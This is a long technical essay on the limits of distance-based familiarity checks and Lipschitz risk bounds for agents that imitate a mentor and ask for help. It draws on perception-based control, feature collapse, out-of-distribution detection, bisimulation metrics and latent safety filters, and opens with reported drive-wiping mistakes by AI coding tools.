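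In February 2026, one wrong character in a script erased the contents of a developer's F: drive, according to a Reddit post summarized in Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026). The developer had asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove temporary Python folders. The script had a backslash before its quotation marks where, according to Notebookcheck, Windows PowerShell needs a backtick, and the older command line read the backslash as the root of the drive. Users of the coding tool Cursor describe similar quoting errors in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. Damage from a single misread space is harder to document. remio's *Google Antigravity Data Loss Alert* blames one for drives that Google's coding tool wiped, but it is a vendor's blog post.

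To apply the guarantee, we can let the state include the proposed command and let the actions be to run it or not. Two different commands are at least one edit apart, so L = 1 per edit is always valid, but this is no more useful than the discrete distance. With ε below 1, the agent asks about every command it hasn't seen character for character. With ε at 1 or more, it may run `rm -rf ~/ plan/` because the mentor approved `rm -rf ~/plan/`, without the space.

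Identical text can also be safe in one place and destructive in another. The command `rm -rf *` deletes everything in whichever folder it is run from. According to Gizmochina, the backslash in the February script can work in certain command-line contexts. If the state contains only the text, a safe case and a destructive one are at distance zero, so no Lipschitz constant L can bound the difference in their risk.

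A distance based on which files each command would delete would separate all these cases. But to compute it, the agent would have to work out exactly how the computer would interpret the command, which the agents in these incidents got wrong.

### Position, speed and what they leave out

Plaut and colleagues let the state be any encoding of the situation, so it could be a short list of physical measurements. For example, a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle would give two dimensions instead of 1.44 million. The designer then has to decide how many metres of distance count as much as one metre per second of speed, and often no fixed ratio is right.

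Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² with an obstacle 60 metres ahead. Its stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in m/s, divided by 16. At 30 m/s it needs 56 metres and stops just short of the obstacle, but at 31 m/s it needs slightly more than 60 metres and hits it. At 10 and 15 m/s it needs about 6 and 14 metres, so both speeds are safe. The second pair of speeds is five times as far apart as the first, yet only the first pair includes a collision. One extra metre per second adds about 1.3 metres to the stopping distance at 10 m/s and 3.8 metres at 30 m/s. The distance left after stopping would be a much better coordinate, but calculating it requires knowing how well the brakes grip.

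Grip is a hidden variable if the agent's state contains only distance and speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 55 metres from an obstacle. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. A mentor who sees ice brakes at once, and a mentor who sees a dry road drives on, but the agent's state is the same in both cases. An agent that learned to drive on from a dry day will do the same on ice, and a second later it can no longer stop before the obstacle. This collapse of two situations into one state also violates the assumption that the mentor's policy assigns one action to each state. Temperature can be hidden in the same way, for instance when a battery is safe to charge only while it is cool.

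Adding grip as a third coordinate fixes this if the car can measure grip. But in the earlier rough estimate for 100 million steps, the third dimension raises the bound from 0.76 to an uninformative 1.7. Camera images may show the ice, so a short list of measurements can leave out relevant information that the raw observation contains.

Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, while danger often depends on direction. If a mentor walked forward at 80 metres on a path with an edge at 90, walking forward is safe at 70 metres but may not be at 91. The proof of the guarantee uses only the distance from the current state to the listed one, so it still works if distance depends on direction. For the action "forward", a designer could count each metre towards the edge as ten. The agent would then copy the action over a tenth of the range in that direction and need at most about ten times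 as many queries in one dimension. But the designer has to know which way the edge lies, and a path with edges at both ends has no single safe direction.

### Perception-based control

A robot rarely measures its physical state directly. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) study a vehicle whose equations of motion are known but whose position must be estimated from camera images by a learned *perception map*. They assume that, within some radius of each training state, the map's error changes by at most S per unit of distance from that state. This distance is between physical states, so two images can differ in every pixel without violating the assumption.

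The proposed estimate of S is the steepest change in error found across images taken on a grid of states around each training state, plus a margin. With ten grid points per dimension and four dimensions (two for position and two for velocity), this takes about 10,000 images. A grid over the pixel values of an 800 by 600 image would take 10^1,440,000 images. The margin relies on the error being Lipschitz, so a jump in error between two grid points could go unnoticed.

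The guarantee has to be circular, because the vehicle stays near its training states only if its perception is accurate, and its perception is accurate only near those states. Suppose the vehicle would stay within 0.3 metres of its training states with perfect perception. Suppose also that the map is off by at most 0.1 metres at those states, that S is 0.2 per metre, and that the controller turns each metre of perception error into at most 2 metres of deviation.

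1. If the perception error is at most e, the vehicle is at most 0.3 + 2e from a training state.
2. At that distance, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.3 + 2e) = 0.16 + 0.4e.
3. The two are consistent only if e is at most about 0.27 metres, which keeps the vehicle within about 0.83 metres of a training state.

This works if the radius is larger than 0.83 metres and if S times the controller's amplification is below 1. With S = 0.5 the product is exactly 1 and there is no bound. (The published formula for the error omits the factor S before the planned deviation, so it is too loose when S is below 1 and can be too small when S is above 1.)

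Dean and colleagues tested this on simple images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For CARLA they used both a neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a method that matches visual features against roughly 200 images with known positions. In every test, the error grew at a bounded rate with distance from the training data. Across 200 runs per setting, controllers designed with the extra condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away and failed. They acknowledge that the feature-matching method may violate the assumption when matching fails, though they saw no such failure with their own controller.

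One approach combines position and velocity in a single distance by taking the largest difference in any coordinate, so a difference of one metre counts as much as a difference of one metre per second. One example instead divides each coordinate by the error the designer will tolerate in it. This is a sensible way to set the weights, but the problem is then how to choose the tolerances.

A perception error has the same effect on the guarantee against catastrophe as collapse. An error of 0.27 metres on a 100-metre path is 0.0027 of the range. With L = 1 over the whole path and the earlier figure of 1,480 mistakes, this error can add about 4 to the regret bound, even if the positions on the agent's list are exact.

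The theory also treats an image as a function of physical state alone, although Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to noise with a limited effect on the perception map. Rain or low sun can make the same position look different, so the perception error can change while the position stays the same, and no finite S can bound that change. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that some existing safety methods don't apply directly, partly because learned perception depends on the environment in complex ways. More varied training data helps, but in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that it limits accuracy in normal conditions, while maps trained for the highest accuracy tend to do poorly when the sensor behaves differently from the training data.

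Later methods still need a valid bound on perception error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) treats this error as an unknown function of the true state and is designed to adapt to readings unlike its training data. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's route and its controller together, so that the route can favour places where perception is more accurate. In a driving test where the vehicle's state was described by three numbers, it was safe in 100% of cases, against 93% reported for an earlier method. Its safety guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid, and a bound calibrated on dry roads may not hold in snow.

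## Can a learned representation supply the distance?

Comparing raw images preserves nearly all differences but ranks their importance poorly, while a short list of physical measurements can leave out details that matter, such as ice on the road. Another option is to train a neural network to turn each observation into a list of numbers, called *features*, and compute distances between those lists.

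To be safe, such a distance must separate two situations if the mentor's action in one would be dangerous in the other. Otherwise it causes collapse, which lowering the familiarity threshold ε does not fix. It must also place close together situations that differ only harmlessly, such as the same road before and after a cloud moves away, or the agent will ask too often.

### Feature collapse

Ordinary training isn't designed to preserve differences that affect risk. A network that learns to read road signs, for example, can ignore whether the road is wet. *Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives different inputs the same features because its task did not require telling them apart. If an agent measures distance in those features, the distance between a wet road and a dry one can be zero.

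Some training methods even encourage collapse, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Their networks feed features to a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts from similarity to known examples and becomes less certain as an input gets farther from them. The training objective rewards fitting the data and penalizes complexity. Once the fit stops improving, training can only reduce the penalty, which is lowest when the features of different inputs nearly coincide or lie along one line. In a test with two clusters of points in a plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, placing a point far from both clusters on top of one of them.

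The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

K_L d(x, x') ≤ r(x, x') ≤ K_U d(x, x')

Here d is the distance between two inputs and r is the distance between their features. The lower bound K_L prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same features, and the upper bound K_U prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. A function that satisfies both is *bi-Lipschitz*.

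One way to get both bounds is to build the network from *residual layers*, which add a learned function g(x) to their input x. *Spectral normalization* can keep g from changing by more than c per unit of distance. If c is below 1, each layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Ten such layers with c = 0.5 can shrink a distance about a thousandfold or stretch it 58-fold. Different inputs still get different outputs, but a dangerous difference can become very small. Even if the input distance was right, the stretching factor κ could be 1,000, which would raise the earlier one-dimensional regret bound from 0.15 to about 150.

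Van Amersfoort's group tested whether the remedy helps a model detect unfamiliar images. They trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, then mixed in SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They measured the *AUROC*, the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared two existing ways of combining a network with a Gaussian process.

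| Method | AUROC with both bounds | AUROC without | Accuracy with both bounds | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 0.498 | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 0.876 | 95.6% | 93.7% |

Without the bounds, SV-DKL was no better than guessing at spotting house numbers, although it classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture, but it shows that high accuracy is no evidence against collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same point with two small networks that perform equally well. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests withholding part of the training data and checking directly that it doesn't collapse, though this can only reveal the kinds of collapse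 that someone thought to test for.

SNGP, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, also uses residual layers and spectral normalization, but its approximation of the Gaussian process takes less computation. In a one-dimensional example, Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP was properly uncertain in a region without data when trained on 1,000 points, but about as confident there as near the data when trained on a million. An agent relying on SNGP might stop asking for help in places it has never been because it has seen many other places.

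### What the two bounds leave open

Later work mostly agrees that the bounds help. In the tests in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), the bounds reduced collapse, mainly because of the residual layers. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, since features that didn't help with the task could still vanish completely. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues against making the Lipschitz constants too small, because this concentrates the features around their mean and so increases collapse.

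A deeper problem is that both bounds depend on a distance between inputs, which someone has to choose. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this choice is difficult for high-dimensional data. In the earlier example, a child stepping into the road changed a camera image by a pixel distance of 24, and a cloud moving away changed it by 60. A network can represent the child as the larger change only if K_U is at least 2.5 times K_L. For a more distant child, with a pixel distance of about 5, the ratio has to be at least 12. Tighter bounds would preserve the wrong ranking, and looser bounds would allow the right one without ensuring that the network learns it.

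The lower bound also limits how far learned features can reduce the number of questions the agent asks. Two images more than ε/K_L apart in pixels are more than ε apart in features, so the agent may have to ask about as many images as it would with pixel distance and a threshold of ε/K_L. In practice, networks avoid this limit by violating the bound. The constrained network of van Amersfoort and colleagues, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this for all possible images must give some different images the same features. The bound can still hold for the images that actually occur, if they vary in few enough ways, but there is no guarantee that the network keeps the dangerous variations.

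### When the distance and the guess come from the same network

If an agent's default learner, which predicts the mentor's action, is a neural network, it could also supply features for the distance. Classifiers tend to give all training inputs of one class nearly identical features. Researchers call this *neural collapse*, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to feature collapse. Neural collapse produces an almost ideal distance on the training data, in which two states are close exactly when the mentor acts the same way in both.

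On new data, this distance mostly reflects the network's prediction. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a ramp where the mentor would take a detour, but the network predicts "drive". The robot's list contains ramps where the mentor drove, and the new ramp's features probably lie among theirs, so the familiarity check finds a close match and the robot drives. The guarantee relied on the check to limit the harm from a mistake to Lε, but here the check fails exactly when the network is wrong. Each of the 1,480 mistakes in the earlier estimate could then be as harmful as the worst available action.

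### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs fall far short of the perfect one to which Plaut and colleagues liken their exact distances.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the popular approach of training a classifier on familiar data and then using its features or its confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Features show whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, and confidence shows whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose, but neither is the same as the input being unfamiliar.

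One study estimated the limit of feature-based detection using networks trained on ImageNet photographs. It trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector never sees the unfamiliar ones in advance. It counted the classifier's remaining error as irreducible. On images of new classes that resemble ImageNet's, this error was still over 5% for the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the figure is an estimate of the limit, not a proof.

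In smaller networks, feature distance can do little better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and a standard measure of feature distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Irrelevant features can hide the relevant difference even when the representation contains it. Keeping only the directions that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in the case examined in detail, the directions that worked for one kind made detection worse for others, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image will appear.

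Detectors based on confidence did poorly too. Li's group set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and across 14 networks an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. In a text test where the classifier was 96% accurate on familiar data, over 92% of unfamiliar examples passed. Familiar photographs that showed several objects often looked unfamiliar to the detectors because the network was rightly unsure which label to give.

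An agent with such a detector would ask for help too often and still be unsafe. In a run of 100 million steps, it would ask on about 5 million familiar ones, yet act alone in most unfamiliar situations. It would keep asking on 5% of familiar steps however long the run, whereas the share of steps on which the theorem's agent asks goes to zero. Raising the threshold would reduce the queries, but the agent would then act alone in even more unfamiliar situations.

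Li and colleagues also tested the usual fixes:

- Training a network to be unsure about a set of example outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
- Adding an "unfamiliar" class worked only for things similar to the examples of that class. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples, recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
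- Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's own parameters got worse as the amount of familiar data grew, because this uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar things still exist.

Modelling the probability of familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so −2 and 2 are equally unusual under it. A model centred far to the left of 0 describes the familiar data poorly but separates the two groups much better. Choosing that model requires knowing that the unfamiliar values lie to the right.

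These tests measure how well a detector flags new kinds of input, whether or not they are dangerous. Accepting a photograph of an unknown but harmless animal counts as an error, while a 3.1 mm spot just past a dangerous threshold would count as familiar. The error rates therefore don't translate directly into a risk of catastrophe.

### Distances built from consequences

A distance can also be based on what happens next instead of what a situation looks like. In reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards, two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. The *bisimulation distance* is a graded version of this:

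d(x, y) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W(x, y, a)

Here R(x, a) is the expected reward for action a in state x, and γ is the discount factor. W(x, y, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states after taking a in x and in y, using d to measure how far probability has to move. The definition is recursive, so one starts with a distance of 0 between all states and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

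Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it is working. In one corridor, every action is always safe. In another, three steps forward take the robot down a stairwell, after which it earns 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, the distance between a robot in the safe corridor and a wrecked one is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because their rewards differ by 1 at every future step. The starts of the two corridors are three steps earlier, so the distance between them is 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 7.3, whether the corridors look identical or are painted different colours.

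The long-run value of each action under optimal behaviour is Lipschitz with constant 1 under this distance, which *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* states as a lemma. One can see why by calculating the value step by step:

1. Start by estimating the value of every state as 0. No two estimates differ by more than d.
2. Update the value of action a in x to R(x, a) plus γ times the expected estimate for the next state. Between x and y, the first part differs by |R(x, a) − R(y, a)|.
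3. The expected estimates for the next states differ by at most W(x, y, a), because the estimates change by at most one unit per unit of d and W is the average distance that the probability has to move.
4. The updated values therefore differ by at most d(x, y). The same is true of the best action's value, which becomes the new estimate for the state.
5. Repeating the update leads to the optimal values, and the bound holds at every round.

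If the reward is the payoff μ(x, a), the same formula gives |μ(x, a) − μ(y, a)| ≤ d(x, y). Risk is then Lipschitz with L = 1, even at a cliff, because the distance itself jumps there. But this works only if the catastrophe already appears in the rewards. Next states affect the distance only through the rewards that follow them, so if the designer's reward function also gives the robot 1 per step at the bottom of the stairs, the two corridors are at distance 0 even though one ends in a fall. As with the distance defined directly by risk, someone has to know about the danger in advance.

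### Copying an action across the distance

*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* compares several such distances, and the differences matter to an agent that copies a mentor.

| Distance between two states | What is Lipschitz under it |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation: compares the same action in both states | The optimal value of each action |
| Lax bisimulation: matches each action with the most similar action in the other state | The optimal value of the state, but not of each action |
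| Largest difference in the optimal value of any action | The optimal value of each action |
| Largest difference in the value of any action under any policy | The value of each action under every policy |

Lax bisimulation is the most dangerous of these for copying actions between states. Suppose one corridor has a stairwell on the left and its mirror image has one on the right. Both states are equally valuable, and "turn right" in one matches "turn left" in the other, so their lax distance is 0. An agent that copied "turn right" from the first corridor to the second would fall down the stairs.

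Tests in the same paper show this trade-off in 100 randomly generated worlds with 200 states and 5 actions. The values of some states were known, and every other state was assigned the value of its nearest known neighbour. Lax bisimulation gave the most accurate state values but could not generalize the values of individual actions, for which the distance based on optimal action values worked best. Ordinary bisimulation did worse because it separates any two states that some sequence of actions can distinguish, even if the difference is irrelevant to good behaviour.

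Computing these distances required a full model of each world. For bisimulation, the time also grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by at least 32. The paper points to neural networks that approximate such distances, but the approximation can reintroduce collapse.

A careless mentor remains a problem under all of these distances. In the paper's example, one action has value s in state s and the other has value s + 1. Both values change gradually with s, but the policy takes the worse action when s is below 0 and the better one otherwise, so its value jumps by 1 at s = 0.

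Requiring the mentor's policy to be continuous would not help either. Another lemma in the paper shows that if the state space is connected, a continuous policy that chooses among finitely many actions must choose the same one everywhere. So if ramp slopes vary continuously, a mentor who drives up some ramps and avoids others has to switch abruptly at some slope.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

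Some roboticists use learned features without assuming that nearby features mean similar risk. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a set of features called a *latent* and predicts how the latent changes after each action. Its *latent safety filter* checks another controller's actions and replaces them when necessary. The paper builds this filter in three steps.

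1. They train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, so that it is positive for safe latents z and negative for failures, such as spilled sweets.
2. They compute a safety value V(z), which is the smaller of ℓ(z) and the best V that any action can reach at the next step. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.
3. While the robot is running, the filter lets the original controller act as long as V is positive and otherwise switches to the action that keeps V highest.

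They tested the filter on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a simulated arm that could push objects but not topple them, and a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. For the car, the world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The summary figures are an F1 score of 0.984 for detecting unsafe states, where 1 is perfect, and 63.6% fewer safety failures than a controller trained by imitation, which still leaves more than a third of the failures. With the real arm, the filter also worked with new bag colours and backgrounds, so its latent representation was insensitive to at least those harmless differences. The method assumes a fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) extends it to constraints that change while the robot is running.

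Nakamura and colleagues assume only that the robot's dynamics are bounded, not that they are Lipschitz, so their assumptions allow jumps in the physics. The classifier may also be nearly discontinuous. Its training penalizes any safe latent that scores below a margin m and any failure that scores above −m. If a safe latent and a failure are 0.01 apart and m is 0.1, the classifier has to fall by at least 0.2 over that distance to avoid a penalty, a slope of at least 20.

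V can still be calculated when ℓ jumps, but discounting can then make the filter miss inevitable failures that are too many steps ahead. To make the calculation converge, the definition of V is replaced by (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ times the original formula. If ℓ is exactly m in safe latents and −m in failures, and failure is inevitable in n steps, then V is m(1 − 2γⁿ), which is negative only if γⁿ is above one half. With γ = 0.9, the filter detects an inevitable failure six steps ahead but classifies one seven steps ahead as safe. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 68 steps, so a designer needs a γ close to 1 if failures become inevitable many steps before they happen.

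The main weakness is the latent representation. Nakamura's group acknowledge that even a perfect solution for V would give assurance only about the robot's own representation of the world, as learned from its training data. The classifier also needs examples of failure. These are easy to collect when the failure is a spilled bag of sweets, but for a real catastrophe they would have to come from a simulator or from other people's accidents.

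### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, analyse what happens when the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent. Any filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action, including Nakamura's, makes the same decision for both states, so it is wrong about one of them.

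World models are prone to this because they are usually trained for prediction rather than safety. Mootz's team cite a 2026 result that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent can do so perfectly while discarding every unstable part of a system. Such an encoder could discard the tilt of a balanced broom, which a robot needs to know to keep the broom upright.

One way to quantify the problem is the largest drop in safety between states that share a latent. This takes the place of Lδ in the regret bound with collapse, but calculating it requires the true states. Mootz and colleagues propose a measure that needs only recorded actions, labelled by whether the robot could still recover afterwards. They group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap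 is 15%, and any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 150 to block every recorded unsafe action. The overlap depends on cell size. If each cell holds a single action, the overlap is zero for any latent, so the measure is only useful for comparing latents at the same resolution.

They compared three designs in a task where a robot navigates past a block that it sees through a camera. One trains a safety classifier on top of a finished world model, another includes the safety labels in the world model's training, and a third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With all three filters calibrated to the same risk, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The encoder reads the camera image directly, so it can keep information the world model discards, but it can't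 recover anything the image doesn't show.

Their calibration gives a guarantee without any Lipschitz constant. It sets the filter's threshold using recorded unsafe actions held out of training, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most p. This needs at least 1/p − 1 recorded unsafe actions, which is 19 for p = 5%. But an agent that must survive a long run needs a much smaller p. If the controller proposes 1,480 unsafe actions during the run, keeping the expected number accepted below 0.15 requires p ≈ 0.0001 and therefore about 10,000 recorded unsafe actions. The guarantee also assumes that new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover new kinds of hazard.

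## Does describing a hazard as a probability remove the jump or hide it?

A designer who knows a risk jumps can describe it as a probability instead. Suppose a spot on an X-ray is dangerous above 3 mm, but scanners are slightly inaccurate and patients differ. The probability of harm then rises gradually with the measured size, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Whether that satisfies the guarantee depends on why the probability rises gradually.

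### A threshold blurred by noise

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that leaving a spot untreated is harmless up to 3 mm and always fatal above it. This risk is a step, so it has no finite L. Now add a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation τ, so that the patient dies if the size x plus the error exceeds 3 mm. The risk becomes

risk(x) = Φ((x − 3)/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The risk is 2.3% at two noise scales below 3 mm, 50% at 3 mm, and 97.7% at two noise scales above. The curve is steepest at 3 mm, where its slope is 1/(τ√(2π)), or about 0.4/τ. With τ = 0.05 mm, L is about 8 per millimetre, and with τ = 0.005 mm it is about 80. For a jump of J instead of 1, multiply these figures by J.

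The table applies this to the earlier rough estimate for 100 million steps, assuming that spots range from 0 to 10 mm and that the alternative treatment is equally risky at every size.

| Noise scale τ | L per mm | Total bound, ε = 0.0001 of the range | Total bound, ε = 0.000001 of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true jump) | none | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| 0.005 mm | 80 | 118 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 mm | 8 | 12 | 0.12 |
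| 0.5 mm | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

Noise can make the bound informative, but it doesn't make patients safer. With τ = 0.5 mm, a 2.5 mm spot that would be harmless without noise carries a 16% risk. The mentor faces that risk too, and the bound improves only because it measures the gap between agent and mentor.

### Noise that is new at every step

Suppose patients really do have different thresholds, which vary around 3 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. A 3.02 mm spot then kills about 66% of the patients who have one, and we can't tell which patients from measuring the spot. The smooth curve is the true payoff function, and it hides no jump. Harder and Peitz prove a related result, that fresh Gaussian noise at every step makes long-run value differentiable even where it would otherwise have no slope at any point.

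Measurement error is a less clear case. Suppose the threshold is exactly 3 mm in every patient, but each scan has a random error of about 0.05 mm. Risk still jumps at a true size of 3 mm, so one spot can be harmless and another fatal even though both have the same reading, which is the collapse described earlier. But risk changes gradually with the reading, and a designer may define the state as the reading.

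That works only if the mentor relies on the same reading. A mentor with a sharper scanner would wait on one spot that reads 3.00 mm on the poorer scanner and order a biopsy on another, so their policy would no longer assign one action to each state, as it can when the mentor uses the poorer scanner too. The error also has to be new each time, because a scanner that always reads 0.05 mm too low only moves the threshold by a fixed amount.

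### A fixed threshold that nobody knows

Now suppose the scanner is exact and the threshold is the same in every patient, but doctors know only that it is near 3 mm. If their belief about it is a normal distribution with a mean of 3 mm and a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, the probability that a 3.02 mm spot is fatal is again 66%. The formula is the same as before, but the probability now describes the doctors' knowledge, because in fact either every 3.02 mm spot is fatal or none is.

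Plaut and colleagues define their target by the worst payoff function, not by an average over plausible ones. Local generalization has to hold for the payoff function itself, which here is a step function.

If the mentor knows no more than the doctors about where the threshold lies, part of the guarantee still holds on average. Suppose a biopsy carries a risk of 0.023, and the mentor switches to it at 2.9 mm, where the smooth curve gives the same risk. The agent never observes payoffs, so with the same mentor it behaves the same way wherever the threshold lies, and we can average its losses over all possible thresholds. The averaged payoffs change gradually, so the bound on summed regret holds for the average.

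Consider one mistake, in which the agent leaves a spot just above 2.9 mm untreated:

- In 2.3% of the possible worlds, the threshold is below 2.9 mm and the patient dies. The mistake adds 0.977 to the risk, compared with a biopsy.
- In the other 97.7%, the spot is harmless and the patient avoids the biopsy. The mistake reduces the risk by 0.023.

The average extra risk is zero, as the theorem implies for a mistake right at the switching point, but the extra risk is not zero in any possible world. In the bad worlds the mentor does badly too, because they leave every spot between the true threshold and 2.9 mm untreated.

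If the mentor knows the threshold, averaging over its possible locations does not help. The mentor switches exactly at the threshold, and leaving a spot untreated above it is fatal wherever the threshold is. Plaut and colleagues' hidden interval is an extreme case. With 10 million sections, one of them special, taking action 0 has a risk of one in 10 million in every state, averaged over all the places where the interval could be. This average is constant, so it is Lipschitz with L = 0, but it leaves out the interval's location, which the mentor knows and the agent needs. An agent that makes a million queries still survives with a probability of at most about 0.1.

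### A hundred agents in one world

The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in how failures cluster. Suppose 100 AI doctors each leave one 2.884 mm spot untreated, and each spot has a risk of 0.01 on the smooth curve.

| | Each patient has their own threshold | One unknown threshold for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no deaths | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more deaths | 0.3% | 1% |
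| Chance that all 100 die | 10^(−200) | 1% |

Someone who wants to avoid even a single death should prefer the fixed threshold, while someone who could cope with a few deaths but not with 100 should prefer the case where patients differ. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, and a smooth risk curve gives only that number.

The track record is also misleading, because 100 survivals in 100 patients are 100 pieces of evidence only if the patients' thresholds differ. If they all share one threshold, the first survival guarantees the other 99, so the record is only one piece of evidence.

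Dependence does the most harm to safeguards that back each other up. Engineers use diagrams called *fault trees* to calculate the chance of an accident from the failures of individual parts. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates "objective" dependence, where the failures themselves are linked, from "state-of-knowledge" dependence, where the estimates of their probabilities are linked.

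Suppose a patient dies only if two agents both misjudge a threshold, each with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If both agents depend on the same unknown threshold and always fail together, the probability is 0.01, and the second agent adds no protection. Intermediate cases are probably more common. For example, each agent's failure rate may be 0.1 in one possible world in ten and zero in the rest. The mean failure rate is still 0.01, but if the errors are independent within each world, both agents fail with probability 0.001, ten times the product of the means.

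### What survival shows about the next step

The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe *given that none has happened before*, and this condition handles both cases correctly if someone updates the probabilities after every step. Suppose one agent leaves 100 spots of 2.884 mm untreated, one after another. If patients differ, every payoff is 0.99 and the product is 0.37. If there is one fixed threshold, the first payoff is 0.99, but the other 99 are 1 because once the first patient survives, such spots are known to be harmless, so the product is 0.99.

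Survival says much less about larger spots. With a fixed threshold, one survival at 2.884 mm changes the risks as follows:

| Size of the next spot | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.884 mm or less | up to 1% | 0 |
| 2.9 mm | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 3.0 mm | 50% | 49.5% |

An agent could try to reach larger spots in small steps, moving to a slightly larger spot each time a patient survives. This doesn't reduce the total risk. If it goes from 2.8 to 3.0 mm in steps of 0.001 mm, no single step carries a risk above about 1.6%, but the probability that it has crossed the threshold by the end is 50%, the same as if it had gone straight to 3.0 mm. If the threshold differed between patients, the same procedure would be far worse, because each of the 200 patients would face a separate risk and the chance that all of them survived would be practically zero.

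The updated risk also gets steeper. Before any survival, its steepest slope is 8 per millimetre. After a survival at 3.0 mm, the slope just above that size is 16, and after one at 3.1 mm it is about 47. Plaut and colleagues let the payoff function change from step to step, even in response to earlier events, but one L has to cover all these functions. An L calculated from the original curve would be too low for an agent that had survived near the threshold.

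### A smooth safety value with the same boundary

Engineers also smooth hazards on purpose, usually because learning algorithms handle jumps poorly. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for *reach-avoid* problems, in which a controller has to, under any disturbance within a set limit, bring a system to a target without breaking a constraint.

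In their small example, the state is a number x that tends to move away from zero. Each step multiplies x by 1.01 and adds 0.01 times the sum of the control, which lies between −1 and 1, and the disturbance, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller has to bring x below −1 without letting it fall to −2. Starting from 0.499, it can do this in about 735 steps even against the worst disturbance. Starting from 0.5, the worst disturbance holds x there forever.

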